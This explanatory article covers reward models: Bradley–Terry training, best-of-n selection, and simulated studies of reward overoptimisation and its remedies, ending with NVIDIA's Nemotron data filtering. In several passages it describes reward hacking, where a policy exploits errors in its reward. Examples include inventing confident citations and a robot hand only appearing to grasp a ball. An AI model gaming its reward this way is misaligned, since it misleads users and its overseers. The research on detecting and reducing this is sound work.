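# Reward models as research tools: selecting data, measuring progress and choosing experiments in AI development

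## What a reward model is and what it can be used for

A reward model takes a piece of text, usually a prompt and a response to it, and returns a number meant to reflect how good the response is. To build one, developers typically have people pick the better response from each of many pairs, then train the model to predict their picks. Its best-known use is in tuning chatbots, which are trained to produce responses that it scores highly. Researchers also use these scores to choose training data, stand in for paid raters, follow a model's progress and decide which experiment to run next.

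### Where the reward model sits in training

A language model is first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. This pretraining produces a base model that has a lot of knowledge but is poor at following instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train the model further on example responses to prompts. They usually compute the loss only on the responses, so that the model learns to answer prompts rather than write them.

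In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model (now called the policy) writes its own responses, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a plain-language account of these stages, calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source" because it only works on responses that the policy already produces occasionally.

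In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scheme that made the method famous, the scores come from a reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its InstructGPT models this way. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, collected human rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts, trained a reward model on the rankings, and ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model made this last stage practical because it could score as many new responses as the algorithm produced. Raters preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

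Training a policy usually maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence between the policy and the model it started from. KL divergence, in nats, is the natural log of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the starting model's, averaged over responses from the policy. It is zero when both models give every response the same probability. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason applies to any use of a reward model, since its scores are least reliable on text unlike its training data.

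Not all training pipelines in 2026 include a reward model. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes how the open Olmo 3 models go through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which tunes the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and then reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that its developers used no reward model because a program could check the responses to every prompt in their reinforcement learning data, and they did not want noise from a learned score to dominate training. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, still has an RLHF stage, but it uses an existing open reward model instead of training a new one.

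### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models that learn from preferences rest on a rule that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Each item has a positive strength p, and the chance that a judge prefers a over b is p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). Writing each strength as e to the power of a score r, which may be any number, turns this into

P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

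The function σ is the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To get the scores, developers take a language model and add one linear layer that outputs a single number at the final token of the response. They then train it to make the observed choices probable, which means minimising, over all preference pairs,

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of a course on RLHF, gives an example in which the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Response A explains Rayleigh scattering, and response B says that it is basically just physics. If the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is σ(2.0 − 0.5), about 0.82. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −log 0.82, about 0.20. If the annotator chose B, the loss is about 1.70, and the gradient on the two scores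 is about four and a half times as large (0.82 against 0.18). Training therefore adjusts the scores most for pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

Adding 10 to both scores leaves the difference at 1.5, so neither the prediction nor the loss changes. A Bradley–Terry score therefore has no natural zero, and researchers have to pick one. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the zero at the average score of the untuned policy. The loss also never compares responses to different prompts, so it doesn't determine how scores for one prompt compare with scores for another.

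A reward model also returns a raw score for any text, including text for which the score means very little. *Why reward models are key for alignment*, an early 2024 post in the Interconnects newsletter, gives an off-the-shelf reward model's scores for a sentence as words are added. "I love to walk" scored −0.385, adding "the dog" raised the score to 2.305, and adding a comma and the word "what" lowered it to −0.201.

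Disagreement among labellers also limits what a reward model can learn. Stiennon and colleagues took unusual care over their raters in their summarisation work, yet the hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time. A reward model trained on such data learns a rough average of several people's preferences. Lambert describes Bradley–Terry as a useful approximation that worked in early RLHF and stayed in use, which seems about right.

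### Other sources of reward

A single number learned from pairs is one design among several.

| Source of the reward | What it learns from | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model (Bradley–Terry) | Preference pairs | One number for the whole response |
| Attribute model | Ratings of single responses | One predicted rating per attribute, such as helpfulness |
| Outcome reward model | Labels of right or wrong for whole solutions | A probability that the solution is correct |
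| Process reward model | Labels for single steps of reasoning | A score for each step |
| Generative judge | Instructions in a prompt, sometimes further training | A written verdict, from which a program reads the score |
| Verifiable reward | Nothing; a person writes the rule or test | Pass or fail, or a computed number |

Scores from attribute models and Bradley–Terry models mean different things because the models learn from different data. Attribute models learn from ratings of individual responses. A response rated 3 on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4 can be compared with a response to a different prompt that was rated 1. Bradley–Terry models learn from preference pairs, which record only which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator preferred, and not how responses to different prompts compare.

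There are two kinds of process reward model, which are easy to confuse because both score each step. One kind is trained to predict whether a step is correct, and the other to predict how likely the step is to lead to the right final answer. Developers estimate that likelihood by having a model finish the solution many times from that point and counting the successes. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a logically correct step does not necessarily raise the chance of a correct answer. It also reports that process models beat outcome models at ranking candidate solutions but not as the target of reinforcement learning, probably because step labels are scarce and the resulting scores are noisy.

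A score for the chance of future success is close to what a critic, or value function, predicts in reinforcement learning. Unlike a reward model, which scores the output produced so far, a critic estimates how much reward is still to come from the current state. It learns from the policy's own attempts and the rewards they received.

Generative judges are language models that write out reasoning or a verdict. Sources disagree on how good they are. In their survey, Liu and colleagues find that generative reward models generally do better than scalar ones but cost more to run. Lambert's lecture says that generative judges tend to score below trained reward models on the field's benchmarks, though they are cheaper to set up. Some of this difference may arise because the survey is about reasoning problems and includes specially trained judges, while Lambert is mainly describing a general model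 with a judging prompt. A judge that only compares two responses gives no independent score for either, which *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) notes complicates its use as a reward. Many developers now give the judge a rubric, a list of explicit criteria that it grades one at a time before a program combines the grades into a single number. The result depends heavily on the quality of the judge, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes.

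A verifiable reward comes from a program rather than a learned model. The program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs code against unit tests. This removes one source of error, but someone must supply the reference answer or tests beforehand, and the program usually returns only a pass or fail, and only at the end. Rules can also reject correct work. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) gives these false negatives as one reason developers turned to trained graders in more complex domains.

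The boundary is less firm than it looks in the table. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a generative judge that its developers trained with verifiable rewards before using it to score a policy. A program checked that the judge's output had the right format and that its grade on each criterion matched an answer key. The key was the median grade of several frontier models, so even this exact check depended on model judgments.

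### Five uses besides the training target

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) groups the uses of reward models by stage: selecting data, training a policy, and choosing among outputs after the model is deployed. A list of their uses in research and development would be somewhat different.

1. Filtering or ranking data. The score decides which responses, problems or documents enter a training set, or in what order a developer takes them.
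2. Replacing people in experiments. Some questions about human feedback would take more labels than anyone wants to pay for. Gao and colleagues let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the human and label 100,000 comparisons. The device is still in use: *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) relies on a reward model in place of human feedback for most of its experiments.
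3. Measuring a model. During the RLHF stage of *Rufus-Air*, the developers computed a reward-model score on held-out prompts every five training steps, far more often than they could have convened raters.
4. Ranking research ideas. Here the text under judgement is a proposal, and the model predicts which of two ideas will give the better result before anyone has run either.
5. Forecasting the value of further work. From an unfinished state, such as a half-explored line of experiments, a model estimates how much more there is to gain by carrying on. This is the critic's task, moved from tokens to research.

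Several systems that use a reward model in one of these ways also use its score to train a model, as RLHF does. They still count as research uses because the trained model produces data or research. It might rewrite web pages for someone else's pretraining run, propose ideas for experiments, or choose what a research agent tries next. An error in the score then passes into a dataset or research plan, and into every model that depends on it.

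### Selecting is a form of optimising

Filtering text by its reward model score shifts the distribution towards whatever the reward model scores highly, as training against the reward model also does. KL divergence can measure the size of the shift. Filtering leaves the policy's weights unchanged, but that alone does not make it safer than training.

The simplest case is best-of-n, which draws n responses to one prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Most developers use "rejection sampling" to mean doing this and then fine-tuning the policy on the selected responses, though some papers use the two names interchangeably. Lambert gives 10 to 30 responses per prompt as a usual range.

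The size of the shift follows from a short calculation. Rank all possible responses by score, so that a random response has a percentile u spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n such draws has density n·u^(n−1), which piles up near the top. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density over the winning responses, and it works out to

log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16 this is 2.773 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats.

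For years papers quoted this formula as an exact value. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n can at most return the good output every time, which is a shift of log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to the true value when the n samples are unlikely to contain duplicates. This tends to be the case for long free-form answers, but for short ones the formula can be far too high.

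The shift from a threshold is easier to calculate. OpenAI's post *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that restricting a distribution to a subset shifts it by minus the logarithm of the probability of landing in that subset. Keeping the top 30 percent of a pool therefore shifts the distribution by log(1/0.3), or about 1.20 nats, almost exactly the figure for best-of-8. The shifts from successive filters add up, so three filters that each keep 30 percent of what they receive leave 2.7 percent of the original pool, a total shift of 3.6 nats. For comparison, in tasks such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need n of around 60,000 to get that far.

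These figures are only a rough guide to the optimisation pressure on a score. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare different methods of optimisation, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain. Two selection rules can also shift the data in different ways. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four scored responses to each. Taking the best response per prompt keeps every prompt, while taking the five best scores overall, known as pooled selection, keeps two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth. Pooled selection therefore shifts the dataset partly by changing which prompts it contains.

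Selection is only certain to raise the proxy, which is the score being optimised. The proxy stands in for a gold measure, which is better or more expensive, such as the judgement of careful human readers. A higher proxy score is evidence of a higher gold score only to the extent that the two are still correlated among the selected responses.

Even random error creates a gap between the proxy and the gold measure. Gao and colleagues analyse a proxy that equals the gold measure plus independent noise. If the gold measure and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, a response that scores two points above average on the proxy is expected to score only one point above average on the gold measure. On average, the other point is noise. Harder selection still helps in this case, but the expected gold score rises only half as much as the proxy score. With real reward models, Gao and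 colleagues saw the gold score rise and then fall as they optimised the proxy further, an effect they call overoptimisation.

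## Reward models standing in for people in experiments

Finding the point where the gold score starts to fall requires measuring it repeatedly while optimising the proxy. This is expensive with human raters, because successive measurements differ only slightly and each one takes many labels. Early papers on RLHF therefore reported overoptimisation mostly anecdotally. Gao and colleagues made it measurable by replacing the raters with a reward model, and most later experiments on the subject have copied their design.

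### The gold model design

The gold model is the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. The proxies are smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on the gold model's labels. The procedure has four steps.

1. A fine-tuned policy writes two responses to an instruction, the gold model scores both, and a program marks the higher-scoring one as preferred. Gao and colleagues held back a tenth of the 100,000 comparisons for testing.
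2. They train a proxy on the other 90,000.
3. They optimise the policy against the proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. The gold scores play no part in this step.
4. They score the resulting responses with the gold model and plot that score against the KL divergence from the starting policy.

Within the experiment, the gold score is correct by definition, so researchers can compute the gap between proxy and gold scores at any point just by running a model. Gao and colleagues also rescaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1, so a gain of 1 is one standard deviation.

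To estimate best-of-n results for many values of n, the experimenter draws a single pool of N responses per prompt and sorts it by proxy score, because drawing n fresh responses for each value would waste most of them. The response in position i, counting from the worst, has the highest proxy score in a random draw of n from the pool with probability (i−1 choose n−1) / (N choose n). In a pool of four with n = 2, the probabilities from worst to best are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Averaging the gold scores with these weights gives the expected gold score of best-of-2, and the same pool can be reused for every other n up to N. The method needs a gold score for nearly every response in the pool, which a model can provide far more easily than a panel of raters.

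### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of the KL divergence, because KL behaves like a squared distance. They found that two simple formulas fit the gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

Here a and b (α and β in the paper) are positive constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. The constant a sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and b sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain.

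With invented constants a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or n of about 1,400. The gold score at the peak is 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25. Best-of-16 already reaches 0.99, about four fifths of the peak, with roughly a ninetieth of the samples. At n = 60,000 the score falls to 1.16. With these constants, going well past the peak wastes a lot of computing but lowers the gold score only modestly.

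The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.4, this is about 4.5, or 20 nats. The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small shifts, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. They chose both formulas by trying different shapes on their data rather than deriving them. But they settled on the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it predicted the gold scores well when they then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000.

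Independent noise alone would only slow the rise in the gold score, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in that data, the proxy learns to reward length, and optimisation then produces answers so long that extra length no longer helps. On this reading, noise lowers a, while failures on unfamiliar text affect b.

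The KL penalty used in RLHF raised the proxy score that a policy could reach at a given KL divergence, but not the gold score. This had the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend on their training settings.

### How proxy size and data change the curves

Larger proxies gave better gold scores. As the proxy grew, a and b for best-of-n changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a barely changed and b fell. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict the peak gold score for a given size of proxy. In the invented example, halving b to 0.1 doubles the height of the peak and moves it to 25 nats. Best-of-n would need about 200 billion samples per prompt to get that far, so nobody using it would see the decline in practice.

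Policy size made less difference to overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

More preference data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that threshold the gold scores improved, but a and b did not follow a simple rule as the data grew. Four passes over the same data gave the same gold score as one, while a single pass over four times as much data did much better.

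Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose such a rule. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the policy may spend, the achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)).

In this argument, the gold scores of possible responses are assumed to be independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy that moves K nats from its starting point can then gain at most σ√(2K), which explains the early part of the curves, where the gold score rises in proportion to d. The labels set a second limit, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and provide no information about any others. A policy can do no better than pick the best response it has labels for, and the maximum of m normal draws is only about σ√(2 log m) above the average. This gives a limit of σ√(2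 log(1 + 2pM)), where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

Increasing KL beyond the second limit can't bring any further benefit. With 100,000 comparisons and an illustrative p of 0.01, that limit is 7.6 nats. In practice, the maximum KL allowed should grow with the logarithm of the number of labels. Under the same rule, collecting more labels helps only a little, because going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, by only about a quarter.

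Aouad and colleagues tested the part about labels with an updated version of the gold model design, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons per prompt, and measured the highest gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in this peak score, compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. But plain log M explained 99.0 percent, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(log M). For the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted better. The data therefore establish that returns to labelling diminish steeply, but support the exact formula less firmly.

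Two features of the test limit its practical use. Aouad and colleagues found each peak by looking at the gold scores, which a developer working with real people doesn't have. They also reweighted responses already sampled from the starting model instead of training a policy with reinforcement learning. They leave both policy training and human preferences to future work.

Developers can also collect labels in rounds. Gao and colleagues worked out what their reinforcement learning formula implies if the developer trains a new proxy on fresh labels k times during optimisation. If a and b stay the same and each round covers a distance d/k, the total score is k × (d/k) × (a − b·log(d/k)), which equals the single-round score plus b·d·log k. Fresh labels thus recover some of the loss that b describes, but do not reduce the noise reflected in a. This result is calculated rather than measured, and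 the formula must fail for large k.

### Testing remedies on a simulated rater

Researchers can also use a gold model to compare ways of reducing overoptimisation. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested replacing one proxy with several. They built on AlpacaFarm, a framework for simulating methods that learn from human feedback (Dubois and colleagues, 2023). AlpacaFarm supplied the instructions, already divided by stage of training, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, which served as the gold model. Coste and colleagues ran each experiment once with clean labels and once with 25 percent of the labels wrong, to imitate disagreement among annotators.

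Their standard ensemble had five proxies, trained on the same data with different random seeds. They compared taking the mean of the scores, taking the lowest score, and taking the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance. Suppose the five proxies give one response scores of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 4.0, and all give another response 1.2. The first response has a mean of 1.6, so averaging picks it because of one outlier. Its lowest score is 0.9, and its mean minus half the variance is about 0.88, so the other two rules pick the second response.

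Neither cautious rule showed any overoptimisation with best-of-n up to n = 12,500. Ensembles of proxies with 44 million parameters raised the final gold score over the average single proxy by about 30 percent with clean labels and about 75 percent with noisy ones. Plain averaging still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated the rest without visibly lowering the score, whereas a single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final score considerably.

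An ensemble helps only where its members disagree. If all five proxies in the example had scored the first response at 4.0, every rule would have picked it. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, citing earlier work by Eisenstein and colleagues. In their own simulation, ensembles of four proxies kept overoptimising during reinforcement learning. This conflicts less with the study by Coste and colleagues than it seems to, since they also needed a KL penalty to fully prevent overoptimisation during reinforcement learning.

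Dai and colleagues propose keeping the policy on text that the reward model can judge. Their proxy outputs a reward and also predicts the next token in the responses it was trained on. When the policy chooses a token to which the proxy assigns a probability below 1 in 10,000, training replaces the usual estimate of future reward with a fixed low value. The diagnosis behind the method has good support within the simulation. In three training runs, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 72 to 76 percent of pairs when the responses contained only familiar tokens, and on 58 to 62 percent when they contained unfamiliar ones.

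*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) changes the reward model itself. Its model compresses each response into an internal representation before scoring it. To discard irrelevant cues such as length, training penalises any information in that representation that doesn't help to predict the preference. In a simulation with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a standard proxy showed the familiar pattern, with the proxy score rising while the gold score fell, and 25 percent label noise made this markedly worse. With InfoRM's model, both scores kept rising, with or without noise.

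### Whether the simulated results carry over to people

All of these experiments measure the distance between a proxy and a gold model. Developers care about the distance between the proxy and people, which also depends on the gold model's errors. The simulation provides no information about those errors.

Suppose that the gold model and the proxy both reward confident citations, whether or not the cited works exist. A policy optimised against the proxy starts to invent references. Both scores rise, so the experimenter sees no overoptimisation, even though readers who look up the references won't find them. A shared fault can also make a good remedy look bad. If both models overrate long answers, a method that corrects this fault in the proxy will lower the gold score.

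Gao and colleagues themselves warned that their results might not transfer because reward models correlate substantially with one another. They also pointed out that human labels can differ from what people really want, and gave the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A gold model can't reveal this kind of error if it learned from the same mistaken labels.

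How much the gold model and the proxies have in common varies between studies.

| Study | Gold model | Proxies | Wrong labels in the noisy version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6B, GPT-3 family | 3M to 3B, GPT-3 family | None |
| Coste and colleagues | 7B, from AlpacaFarm | 7M to 1.3B, Pythia | 25% |
| Miao and colleagues | 7B, Vicuna | 70M to 1.4B, Pythia | 25% |
| Dai and colleagues | 8B, Llama 3 | 774M to 2.7B, GPT-2 and small Llama-type models | 15% |
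| Aouad and colleagues | 70B, Llama 3.3 | 0.6B to 4B, Qwen3 | 33.6% |

Taking the gold model from a different family probably removes some shared errors, but not those that the proxies learn from the gold model's own labels. Adding label noise doesn't solve the problem either. Coste and colleagues mislabelled a fixed share of pairs, while Aouad and colleagues drew labels from the Bradley–Terry model, so pairs with close scores were mislabelled more often. The second method is more realistic, but with both methods the errors tend to cancel out given enough data. Errors from a habit that most raters share, such as trusting a confident tone, don't cancel out, because they push the labels in the same direction.

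The simulation may also overstate the problem. The smallest proxy in the original experiment was 2,000 times smaller than the gold model. A developer's reward model is usually a capable language model, and it may track human judgement better than a tiny network tracks a large one. Because the simulation could overstate or understate the problem, developers shouldn't use its fitted constants to decide how far to optimise a real system. Comparing two methods under the same gold model is easier to defend, provided that neither method targets a fault that the gold model also has.

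Researchers defend the design mainly on practical grounds. Dai and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, "nearly all prior works" on reward overoptimisation rely on synthetic settings, because human evaluation is expensive and can't provide numerical scores quickly enough during training. The amount of scoring involved supports this explanation. For their best-of-n curves, Coste and colleagues generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, then scored them with the proxy and gold models, which took about 700 GPU-hours in all. A person reading one response a minute would need about a century of full-time work to score all 12.5 million.

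Two of the studies also tested their policies beyond the gold model, each using another language model as the judge. Miao and colleagues trained reward models on real human preferences and had GPT-4 compare the resulting policies, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. On prompts that ask for helpful answers, the policy trained with their reward model won 54.5 percent of comparisons against one trained with a standard reward model, and lost 12 percent. Against one trained with an ensemble, it won 43.1 percent and lost 23.8 percent. On the AlpacaFarm prompts, it was about level with a policy whose reward model was made by averaging the weights of several, winning 30.3 percent and losing 29.2 percent. The simulation's broad result held up, but the size of the advantage depended heavily on the task and the competitor. Miao and colleagues also observed that the wording of GPT-4's instructions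 affected the win rates.

Dai and colleagues trained policies against a 7-billion-parameter reward model, without a gold model, and had GPT-4o compare versions of the policies saved after 79 and 158 training steps. They computed Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, from the win rates.

| Method | Elo at 79 steps | Elo at 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1182 | 1164 |
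| Ensemble, lowest score | 1202 | 1195 |
| Behaviour-supported regularisation | 1225 | 1254 |

The untrained policy scored 1178. The proxy reward rose throughout for all three methods, so ordinary reinforcement learning again shows the pattern of overoptimisation. The three methods rank in the order the simulation would suggest. The paper calls these results human evaluation, but GPT-4o judged them.

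The paper also calls the drop for ordinary reinforcement learning severe, but the earlier version won only 52.6 percent of head-to-head comparisons. Even a human panel would need about 1,500 comparisons to distinguish that from a coin toss with reasonable confidence. The gap between the first and last methods at 158 steps is much easier to detect. Behaviour-supported regularisation won 63.1 percent of those comparisons, so a couple of hundred human judgements would be enough to check it.

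That is a small number compared with the 33,000 prompts for which InstructGPT used human rankings. Having people score every point on a curve would cost too much, but that doesn't justify leaving them out of the final comparison between methods. GPT-4o's agreement with the simulation is some evidence that the ranking of remedies isn't specific to one gold model. It is weaker evidence that people would rank them the same way, because a large language model may share the gold model's bias toward fluent, detailed or confident text.

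## Filtering synthetic training data at NVIDIA

Companies also use reward models to choose training data for the models they release, but they have no gold model to check those choices against. Meta used rejection sampling for its Llama 2 chat models in 2023, fine-tuning the smaller models on responses selected from the largest model's output. For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta ran six rounds of rejection sampling, fine-tuning and then DPO. In June 2024 the chipmaker NVIDIA published a pipeline in which models wrote many of the prompts as well as the responses.

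### Nemotron-4 340B step by step

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a base model, a chat model and a reward model, each with 340 billion parameters. The reward model is an attribute model. To build it, NVIDIA replaced the base model's last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that scores five attributes of a response: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. NVIDIA trained the model on HelpSteer2, a dataset of 10,000 human-annotated examples. A weighted sum of the five scores gives an overall score. NVIDIA found this design better than pairwise models at separating helpfulness from length and at distinguishing responses of similar quality.

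The pipeline has four steps.

1. Prompts. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model, wrote questions and writing tasks on 3,000 topics, questions about web documents, and mathematics and Python problems built around some 29,000 keywords. The developers added real users' prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations.
2. Dialogues. A model played both user and assistant for three turns, with a set personality for the user.
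3. Filtering. The reward model scored each dialogue, and the developers dropped those below a threshold.
4. Preference pairs. Several intermediate models answered each prompt. Where a known answer or a program could settle which responses were correct, it did. Otherwise, the reward model's scores decided which response to mark as chosen and which as rejected.

NVIDIA calls the threshold in the third step "predetermined", but its description of the step omits both the value and the share of dialogues that passed. Without that share, readers can't calculate how far the filter shifted the data.

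In earlier rounds, the developers had a prompted language model compare each pair of responses twice, once in each order, and kept only consistent verdicts. They switched to the reward model because it scored higher on the hardest chat questions in RewardBench, a public test of how often a model prefers the better of two responses. The reward model was right 87 percent of the time and the prompted judge 54 percent, barely better than guessing. The judge was a weak baseline, though, since the same report lists versions of GPT-4 at about 75 percent.

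The reward model also influenced preference training in two less obvious ways. NVIDIA added a fine-tuning loss on the chosen responses to DPO, so these had to be good in themselves and not merely better than the rejected ones. The reward model picked out pairs with good chosen responses, which left 160,000 pairs. The developers then used a new method, reward-aware preference optimisation, on 300,000 pairs that they had filtered less strictly. DPO keeps pushing two responses apart even if the rejected one is nearly as good. The new method instead trains the policy π, starting from a reference model π_ref, so that

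β·log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β·log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)) ≈ r(chosen) − r(rejected),

where r is the reward model's score. The loss compares the two sides after the sigmoid has turned each into a probability of preferring the chosen response. A reward gap of 0.2 therefore sets a target of 0.55, and a gap of 3 sets a target of 0.95, whereas DPO aims for 1 in both cases. This uses more of the information in the scores, but it also means that an error in the size of a gap affects training even when the order is right.

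NVIDIA then repeated the process. The first chat model trained on Mixtral's data outperformed Mixtral and replaced it as the generator for the next round. NVIDIA attributes the improvement between rounds to both a stronger base model and better data.

The dataset sizes roughly match the claim that over 98 percent of the alignment data was synthetic. People annotated about 20,000 examples, half for supervised fine-tuning and half in HelpSteer2. Fine-tuning used 800,000 coding examples and 200,000 general ones, and adding the two preference sets brings the total to about 1.46 million, which makes the human share about 1.4 percent. That share understates how much the model depended on people, because the 10,000 examples in HelpSteer2 were used to train the reward model that filtered and ranked much of the rest.

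### What later Nemotron models do

In NVIDIA's more recent reports, the reward model scores the policy's responses during reinforcement learning. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a generative judge that was itself trained with reinforcement learning, on two sets of human preferences and some synthetic safety data. NVIDIA prefers generative judges to Bradley–Terry models, arguing that they generalise better and so make reward hacking (a policy exploiting errors in its reward) less likely. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), such a judge compares every pair of responses to a prompt, which would take 120 comparisons for 16 responses. NVIDIA also adjusts the scores for length and gives good short responses a bonus. With *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA released the judge as well as the model.

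Programs supply much of the remaining reward. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the reinforcement learning data for Nemotron 3 Nano as 93,244 tasks of seven kinds, including competition mathematics, programming problems with up to 50 tests each, and output that must fit a given format. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), training on all tasks at once was more stable and less prone to reward hacking than the company's earlier practice of training in stages. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) also uses outside checks to train a newer model in the family on tool use. The reward is the share of required criteria that the model meets, minus penalties for forbidden actions. The use of these rewards does not imply that NVIDIA has stopped filtering its fine-tuning data.

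### Whether filtering caused the gain

NVIDIA tested Nemotron-4 after each stage of training. The largest late gain was on IFEval, which measures whether a model follows instructions such as writing a required number of paragraphs. The score rose from 61.7 to 78.2 percent in the first round of reward-aware optimisation, but a program, rather than the reward model, had ranked the responses to prompts of this kind. Comparing stages also can't separate the effect of the filter from that of more training, a new loss or different prompts. Researchers would have to train the same model twice, with and without the filter, to isolate its effect.

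Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, used a reward model to filter synthetic data on a small scale. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 simulated conversations, using either the best of four assistant responses according to the reward model or ordinary samples. With GPT-4 judging answers to 80 questions, the model trained on selected responses beat Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, 54.3 percent of the time, compared with 40.0 percent for the model trained on ordinary samples. On a benchmark of 221 questions about helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, they scored 67.8 and 66.0 percent, a difference of about four questions. The prompt that set up the simulated assistant mattered more than selection. Replacing it with a standard prompt, without any selection, cut the win rate from 40.0 to 15.0 percent.

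*Atla Selene Mini* (2025) reports a cleaner test. Selene Mini is an 8-billion-parameter judge that Atla trained on 16 public datasets. Atla used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, to score examples in four of the largest datasets, which it suspected of varying widely in quality. It then trained on equal-sized subsets, such as 20,000 examples selected by ArmoRM and 20,000 random ones. Filtering clearly improved the results for some datasets and made little difference for others.

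This result fits the idea that filtering helps only where a dataset contains many bad examples that the scorer can recognise. It probably overstates the benefit of filtering slightly, because Atla used the same kind of trial run to choose the threshold for each dataset. Keeping the subsets equal in size isolates the effect of selection, but it does not show whether a developer does better with the selected 20,000 examples or with the whole dataset.

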